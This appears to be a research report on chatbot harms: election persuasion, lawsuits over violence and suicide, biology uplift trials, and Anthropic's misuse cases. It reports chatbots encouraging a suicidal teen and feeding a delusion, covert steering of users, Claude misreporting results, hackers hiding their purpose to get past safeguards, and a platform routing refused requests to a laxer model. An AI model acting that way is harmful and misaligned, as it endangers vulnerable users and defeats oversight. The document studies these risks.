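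The warnings lowered belief in the rumours modestly, by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, from an average starting belief of 4.7. The reduction was 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election, about a week or two later. People who read the articles without a warning believed the rumours slightly more than before, while those who saw a warning believed them slightly less. The warnings also increased confidence in the national vote, but that effect was no longer detectable after the election, when Republicans' confidence jumped because their candidate had won.

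Belief in rumours that the warnings hadn't mentioned fell even more, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance to election rumours. The false articles may also have undone part of the warnings' benefit for the rumours they covered.

Articles did about as well as chatbots at reducing belief in the rumours. The article group had only 624 people, so the study could have missed a small difference. If the result holds up, election officials could publish a good explanation instead of running a chatbot, which would be much cheaper and wouldn't require anyone to have a conversation.

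Chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. A chatbot's effect on its users' beliefs depends heavily on what its operator tells it to argue.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed immediately. Velez and colleagues tested what would happen if a chatbot's owner tried to steer users less obviously.

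Researchers built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and 3,160 registered voters from three states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary version's users had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

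Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have changed the result by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The confidence interval for the covert effect runs from zero to about double the estimate, so covert persuasion may have had no effect.

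The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. Participants still found the covert version slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

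Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterms. Of every 10,000 conversations, about 51 concerned elections or voting, and one asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

This is the best evidence so far on everyday use, though it covers only one issue and one way of steering a chatbot. Persuasion was probably easier than it would normally be, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it. It was harder in another respect, since the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive. The experiment also doesn't cover fake videos, hidden propagandists or a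 chatbot that repeats a false claim when somebody asks about it.

### The case that the fears are overblown

The field experiment fits a 2023 argument by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier that demand, not supply, limits the spread of misinformation. Anyone who wants false stories can already find more free ones than they could read, yet the average internet user sees very few. A small group of highly partisan or distrustful people consume most of them. Conspiracy theories are about equally available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that people's circumstances matter more than the amount of material. Any additional false articles produced by AI would still compete for a limited amount of attention.

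Simon, Altay and Mercier make a similar argument about quality. Photoshop has allowed people to make convincing fakes for decades, and propagandists who don't polish their content may not need to. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it does the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall.

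On personalised messages, they point out that targeted political advertising has small effects at best and that reaching people costs more than writing the messages. They also thought that language models knew too little about individual users to tailor messages well. That is no longer true of chatbots that remember past conversations, but their conclusion still holds, since giving models personal details in the British experiments added less than half a point.

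After the 2024 elections, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) added evidence from real campaigns. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Researchers who removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Americans spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 elections, and Simon and Altay argue that if persuading voters were easy, somebody would probably have managed it already. They also think attention to AI distracts from more serious threats to elections, such as laws that stop people from voting and the intimidation of election officials.

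### Where the argument is weaker

The sceptics are most convincing when they argue against the fear of a flood of fake articles, and investigators' findings on chatbot-written propaganda support them. Their case is weaker for conversations with chatbots. Simon, Altay and Mercier based their argument partly on how hard it is to persuade anyone, but later experiments show that a few minutes with a chatbot can change opinions considerably, at least for a while.

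Cost matters more for conversations than for articles. A campaign can already send a million text messages cheaply, but replying to everyone who answers takes a lot of staff. In the contest with human persuaders, professional canvassers earned £140 an hour and were less effective than the AI. The sceptics are right that reaching people is expensive, but in this case much of the expense was paying people to talk. AI largely removes that expense, though people still have to be willing to reply.

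Volume can also matter even when nobody reads most of the material, because a chatbot selects pages for its users, even in data voids that propagandists have filled. The demand argument assumes instead that people choose what they read. A voter who asked Gemini about the accusation against James Talarico would have wanted the truth. Simon, Altay and Mercier mostly set aside chatbot errors that reach well-meaning users because they didn't see how these would spread and become a serious risk to society. That was reasonable in 2023, when far fewer people got their news from chatbots.

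Private conversations are harder to assess. In 2023 the sceptics called it "entirely speculative" that AI might befriend people under a false identity and then mislead them. The exiled Iranian group that used Claude to impersonate an activist has since done something close to this, on a small scale. Fact-checkers can respond to a public post, but they don't see private messages. Outsiders could test a public chatbot for bias by regularly asking it the same questions, as Velez and colleagues point out, but they can't test a fake friend on Telegram this way.

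People may also trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post, but the evidence for this is weak. The experiment in which people believed they were talking to a human expert suggests that the arguments matter more than who makes them, but it compared AI with an expert, not with an anonymous account on X. In the field experiment, the covert chatbot had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted it, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

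Simon, Altay and Mercier's calculation about reliable news compares the total influence of true and false content, but reliable news about football or the economy doesn't correct a false belief about where to vote. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with strong news media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

Researchers have answered the second of the three questions best. AI can change people's opinions in a conversation, usually for a limited time. People often can't recognise AI-made content, though accuracy figures soon go out of date. Researchers still mostly don't know whether persuasive AI reaches enough voters to change an election. The one long field experiment suggests that a chatbot used for everyday tasks doesn't, but nobody has run a comparable test of campaigns or covert accounts that start the conversation themselves.

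## In which real cases have chatbots helped someone do harm?

Chatbots have clearly helped criminals and spies break into computer networks. In violent attacks, suicides and possible weapons research, there is often good evidence that someone consulted a chatbot, but rarely that the outcome would have been different without it.

### Attacks on people

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, according to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device.

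In a statement recorded by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. That is plausible, and as a Green Beret he probably knew more about explosives than most people. Nearly a week later, investigators still weren't certain what had set off the explosion, so it is hard to say how much any answer contributed. He had sent at least 17 questions about explosives and firearms within an hour, in plain English. Tom's Hardware reported that McMahill knew of no government system that would have flagged them, and OpenAI's statement didn't indicate that the company had noticed them at the time.

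Guy Bartkus, who died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, had help from another person. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) describes a federal complaint against Daniel Park, whom Bartkus had met in online forums. In January, Bartkus asked an AI chat application about explosives. Three days later Park came to stay with him for about two weeks, and the authorities say the two men experimented together in the Bartkus family's garage. Park also supplied materials, and investigators found handwritten notes on explosives at his home.

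Bartkus therefore had another source for the information, who could also provide supplies and practice. Park died in federal custody that June, so no court will weigh his contribution against the chatbot's at trial. There is no public indication that the application's developer had flagged Bartkus.

Two knife attacks in 2025 required little technical knowledge. Israeli prosecutors alleged that a minor accused of attempting to stab someone at a police station in Tira had asked ChatGPT about possible attacks. Public reporting doesn't establish what ChatGPT answered or whether it helped (AI Incident Database, 2026). In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school, and a manifesto attributed to him claimed that he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1489*). If ChatGPT made a difference in either case, it probably did so by encouraging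 the attacker or helping him organise his thoughts, since he could easily have found the facts elsewhere.

A shooting at Florida State University killed two people in April 2025. Victims' families allege that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, discussed mass shootings, firearms and activity on campus with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI failed to act on the conversations. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487*. His criminal trial won't begin until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

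OpenAI identified Ikner's account only after the shooting. It argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). This resembles the usual argument about baselines, but it doesn't address the possibility that a long conversation made an attack more likely.

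### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at the school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its automated systems flagged her conversations about gun violence. The company considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet its threshold, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

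Victims' families began suing OpenAI in the spring, and another thirty complaints followed on 2 September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia filed its own suit later in September, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

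An amended complaint from December alleges that Van Rootselaar played out the attack dozens of times in conversations with ChatGPT and received practical help with weapons equipment, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. In a court filing made public on 7 December, it said ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

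Those numbers don't include the harmful requests that ChatGPT answered, and a single useful answer could matter more than many refusals. They are also awkward for OpenAI, because 1,800 refusals gave the company many warning signs about this user. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she complained about a newer version and said she would switch to another AI tool. If she did switch, ChatGPT's safeguards may have worked as intended without making anyone safer.

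The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI both of making the attack more likely and of failing to prevent it. The second accusation doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's answers helped the attacker, because OpenAI knew something in June 2025 that the police might have acted on. It is uncertain how the police would have acted, because they had already visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health.

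In *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts towards action. They described cases in which tactical advice and steady encouragement had sped up someone's planning before others intervened. This is one of the few direct comparisons with the internet, but it rests on professional judgement about unnamed cases, and these specialists rarely meet people who said something violent to a chatbot and then did nothing.

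### Suicide and self-harm

Encouragement is also central to the lawsuits over suicides. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, but his parents allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about suicide and offered to help write a suicide note. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. The family later also alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules on the subject in the year before he died.

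In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the terms of use. The argument about terms may matter legally, but it has little to do with whether the conversations harmed him. His history matters more because it bears on what might have happened without the chatbot. It doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed, since bad advice is most likely to hurt people already at risk. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

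Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Google faces a similar case over the death of Jonathan Gavalas. Court records quoted by Court Watch allege that Gemini encouraged his delusion that he would join an AI wife in another world, and that it helped him write a farewell letter to his parents. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

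According to Bond, plaintiffs had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies by the start of September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harms to chatbot users or their victims. Most concerned ChatGPT, and the count excludes the thirty new Tumbler Ridge complaints. In an older case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service offering conversations with invented characters, in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no court will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

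The suits coincided with changes to ChatGPT. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can alert parents to signs that a teenager is in acute distress. It also began sending sensitive conversations to models that work through a problem before answering. In October it released an update made with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI said the update had reduced undesirable answers in mental-health conversations by 65% to 80%, but that figure doesn't show whether fewer people came to harm. The company later began estimating users' ages and withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from ChatGPT.

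Whether ChatGPT does suicidal people more harm than good would be difficult to measure, because so many people use it. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users die by suicide at the world's average rate, about 2,000 of them do so every week even if ChatGPT has no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dozens of terrible transcripts could come from a chatbot that helped most of these people and harmed a few, or from one that did more harm than good. The lawsuits can establish what happened to particular people, but not whether ChatGPT does more harm than good overall.

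### Biologists with unclear aims

The Anthropic report of September 2026 that described nine influence cases also covers five in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It banned their accounts and withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
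|---|---|---|
| Changes to a mosquito-borne virus, planned at a military institute | Later editing of research papers and other outputs | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
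| Animal venoms as a source of new medicines | A catalogue of venom components and software to optimise them | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Design work and progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic says its classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers, let the last two projects go ahead largely by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas these projects involved trained scientists working on new compounds.

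The bans had limited effect in the first case. The user had reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The operator regained access within days and, with Claude writing much of the code, changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model.

There are good reasons to doubt that these were weapons projects. The work was dual-use, so a vaccine developer might ask the same questions as a weapons developer. The scientists hid their locations, but anyone using Claude from a blocked country has to do that. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

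Anthropic had more specific grounds for concern in some cases, such as the military institute and a user's request to keep toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic also points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of scientists who believed their work was basic or defensive. The point is fair, but it makes the suspicion almost impossible to disprove, because innocent-looking research could always be part of a secret programme.

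Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't identify the projects. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two experts who read the report before publication were alarmed. One of them, the former American defence official Andrew Weber, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That goes further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Anthropic proposes offering the most capable biology models only to users it has verified, which may be sensible, but the company has a commercial interest in the proposal.

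Anthropic judged Claude's help with bird flu to be mostly clerical and said the five cases weren't evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude had made worse. Writing a grant application in an hour probably saved somebody weeks, but the hard part of the project would be the laboratory work that followed.

### Rockets and drones

Intent is much clearer in the report's six cases involving conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four of the groups used Claude to develop software or specifications for weapons, and the other two used it to buy restricted goods or gather intelligence.

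The Yemeni group, which Volz identifies from context as the Houthi militia, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in place of human software engineers on a guided rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that no longer depended on Claude.

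A small Russian team wrote code, with Claude's help, for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets without human approval. The team tested the code in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no use in combat. All the weapons developers already had relevant expertise and hardware, so Claude mainly saved them time and labour. That can still help a militia considerably if it has trouble recruiting engineers.

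### Computer crime

Hackers can use AI to carry out a crime as well as to prepare for it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code against about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers hid the purpose of the work and broke into a few of the targets, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

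The hackers chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, including searching for weaknesses, obtaining passwords and sorting stolen data, while the hackers made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers couldn't rely on it entirely.

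The 80% to 90% figure is less informative than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. Ordinary software already performs thousands of steps in an attack and isn't considered autonomous. Security researchers such as Kevin Beaumont also criticised the company for publishing none of the technical traces defenders normally use to recognise an attacker. Anthropic's 2026 report includes such traces for several operations, which makes some of the newer claims easier to check.

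In one of those operations, Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents revised the group's hacking tools whenever security software detected them, work that used to take programmers time. In another, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic argues that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. That is probably true for a lone criminal, but state espionage services and large criminal groups carried out big thefts before they had AI.

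The labour saved by using a chatbot is easier to estimate in a fraud case. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. If an employee could write 1,000 messages a day, the company would have needed roughly 170 people working every day. It did employ some people, mostly for tasks Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls.

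### Which hackers are most dangerous?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed and how much damage the activity caused or could cause.

The users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of hacking techniques they used was no better a predictor, and using a programming tool instead of the ordinary chat window made no measurable difference. The best predictor was whether they used Claude for hands-on work inside a network they had already entered, especially to move from one computer to another. Only 54 accounts did this, and their average score was 56.4,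 compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Most users wanted help with preparation, and about two-thirds used Claude to develop malicious software.

This is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but the result is partly built into the score, because someone already inside a victim's network will almost inevitably score higher for damage than someone writing a program at home. The score also adds its components together, so an account can look dangerous without any evidence of a victim. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

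The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The 832 accounts were only those with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all hackers who use Claude, let alone those who use other models.

The Chinese espionage group scored 100 for risk, although it used about 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. It stood out because it had built a system that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another, a difference that a count of the techniques requested would not show.

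### Use and uplift

Computer crime provides the best evidence of uplift, which Anthropic defines in this context as the additional harm caused with AI. Company logs record the AI doing work that a person would otherwise have had to do, and there are real victims. The evidence lacks a comparison with similar hackers who had no AI. Anthropic's estimates of uplift, based on speed, scale and depth, are judgements by its own investigators. They are most convincing for individuals who couldn't have assembled a team.

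In suicide cases, the transcripts can be long and detailed enough to show how someone's thinking changed during the conversations. Internet search is a poor baseline, because the person might otherwise have confided in a friend, a crisis line or nobody. If a case goes to trial, lawyers and experts for both sides could examine the full record, which outsiders lack.

The attacks show less uplift from chatbots. Livelsberger had military training, Bartkus had an accomplice, and the stabbings needed little information. So far, Tumbler Ridge is stronger evidence that OpenAI missed an opportunity to warn the police than that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. That could change if the full conversations show that ChatGPT moved Van Rootselaar closer to violence or gave her help that she couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

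The biology cases are the weakest evidence that chatbots help people do harm, because nobody has established that the users wanted a weapon or that Claude brought them closer to one. That isn't very reassuring, since a single successful biological attack could kill far more people than all the attacks described here. Researchers therefore can't wait for real cases to show how much chatbots help and have to rely on controlled trials.

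## Do chatbots make biological weapons easier to build?

Chatbots make the written part of dangerous biology much easier. Novices who use them answer hard questions much better than novices with only the internet, and trained biologists write better plans with them. The evidence that chatbots help with laboratory work is weaker. The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit, but it used models from mid-2025, and too few participants finished to rule out a moderate benefit.

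### Why biology is the most studied case

By July 2025, every safety framework published by a leading AI company mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic takes the risk seriously mainly because a disease can spread far beyond its first victims, while most other weapons do their damage in one place. It also thinks cheaper supplies and equipment have removed some practical obstacles. It considers an actual attack unlikely but very harmful if it happened.

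Governments can limit nuclear weapons by guarding a few rare materials, but much of what a biologist needs is sold commercially. Skill is therefore one of the main barriers for a novice, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out. Unlike a website, a chatbot can look at a failed experiment and try to suggest what went wrong.

The first studies were fairly reassuring. In January 2024, RAND published a study in which small teams planned a fictional biological attack. Teams with a chatbot didn't write significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. OpenAI then tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving GPT-4 to about half of each. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically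 significant, but with only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

By mid-2025, the models were much better. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic ran trials much like RAND's, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to participants who had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, than to those with only the internet. They also found far fewer critical failures in the Claude group's plans. Anthropic acknowledged that such trials are imperfect stand-ins for a real attempt, which would also take materials, persistence and practical skill.

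### 153 novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested practical skill directly in a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from a biological field.

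Participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled a dangerous process using safer substitutes. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out how to use the equipment and which items to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

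The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices, including search engine summaries. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning their group. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

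The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, helped fund the study. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The team publicly registered its main measure before the participants began.

| Laboratory task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task, which included a design step done on a computer | 16% | 18% |
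| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up task | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The team had chosen completion of all three core tasks as its main measure, and the AI group did slightly worse on it. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three-quarters of the time.

### What nine people can show

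Those percentages come from four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. Active Site says one or two lucky participants could change the result.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues report that, at the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

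The trial's result is firmer in percentage points. The internet group's completion rate was 1.4 points higher than the AI group's, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from roughly ten points worse with AI to seven points better. Specialists and top forecasters had predicted beforehand that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, a gain of 15 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices much less help than predicted, at least within eight weeks. It is weak evidence on whether the models doubled a small number of successes, which would matter a lot if a single success could start an epidemic.

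The successes were also concentrated in a few capable people. If success on the second core task were unrelated to success on the third, about four of the 153 participants would have completed both, but at least nine did. Capable novices may therefore be a greater concern than average ones, since someone who persists in trying to build a weapon is unlikely to be average.

Other measures favoured the AI group. On the first core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group typically succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% to 63%, and statistically significant. But this was one of several such comparisons, and at least one could easily look significant by chance.

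Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead at many steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

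The researchers also pooled all five tasks in another statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it partly assumes that AI helps with different tasks to a similar degree. The most likely interpretation of the trial as a whole is still that AI helped modestly.

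### Better results in writing

Novices gained far more from models of about the same age in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, all done on a computer. Some participants could use several leading models, and the others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

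The main finding is that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, although novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The reported figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, so it is larger than the increase in accuracy.

The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. They averaged 41% to the experts' 31% on one and 28% to 22% on another. The experts won the fourth, 33% to 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI, so the results don't show that a novice with a chatbot knows more than an expert. Experts with a chatbot might well have scored higher than either group.

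The chatbots often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the test that the experts won, the best model scored 49% by itself, nearly twice the average of the novices using such models. The novices evidently ignored good advice or asked for it badly, and a more skilful user could have got more out of the same models.

On one long task, the AI group did no better than the internet group, scoring 53% compared with 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the AI group's advantage, since a chatbot is most useful for finding the right information. That explanation is uncertain because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

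The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a science background, did six of the eight sets of tests, switching between using AI and working without it from one task to the next. A few found some of the questions online. About nine in ten AI users gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, but that figure doesn't measure how often the safeguards blocked them.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. Zhang and colleagues measured how well people answer difficult questions. Their results support the claim that chatbots give novices access to specialist knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that chatbots may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their study did not test this because no participant did laboratory work.

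Two small pilots tested novices in a laboratory. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons lab, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. After second attempts, the ChatGPT group's total rose to four. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two.

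The Los Alamos researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera. It kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The text version they used instead avoided this mistake, but volunteers said its long answers slowed them down.

Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no sign that Claude helped. The tasks were fairly basic, and all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so there was little room for improvement.

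### Is practical skill the barrier?

The usual explanation for the gap between the written tests and Active Site's trial is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Even when a chatbot explains a procedure correctly, a novice may carry it out clumsily or not notice that it has gone wrong.

Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users of AI were no more likely to complete the first core task.

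But Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge: judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, physical skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge that exists only in a team whose members rely on one another. A good chatbot might supply much of the first kind. It can't supply physical skill, although a novice can gain that through practice.

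Jia and colleagues of SecureBio argue that security specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience as a defence. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months before they can carry out a whole procedure reliably, and years before they can diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. They also point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including some still at school, enter an annual engineering biology competition.

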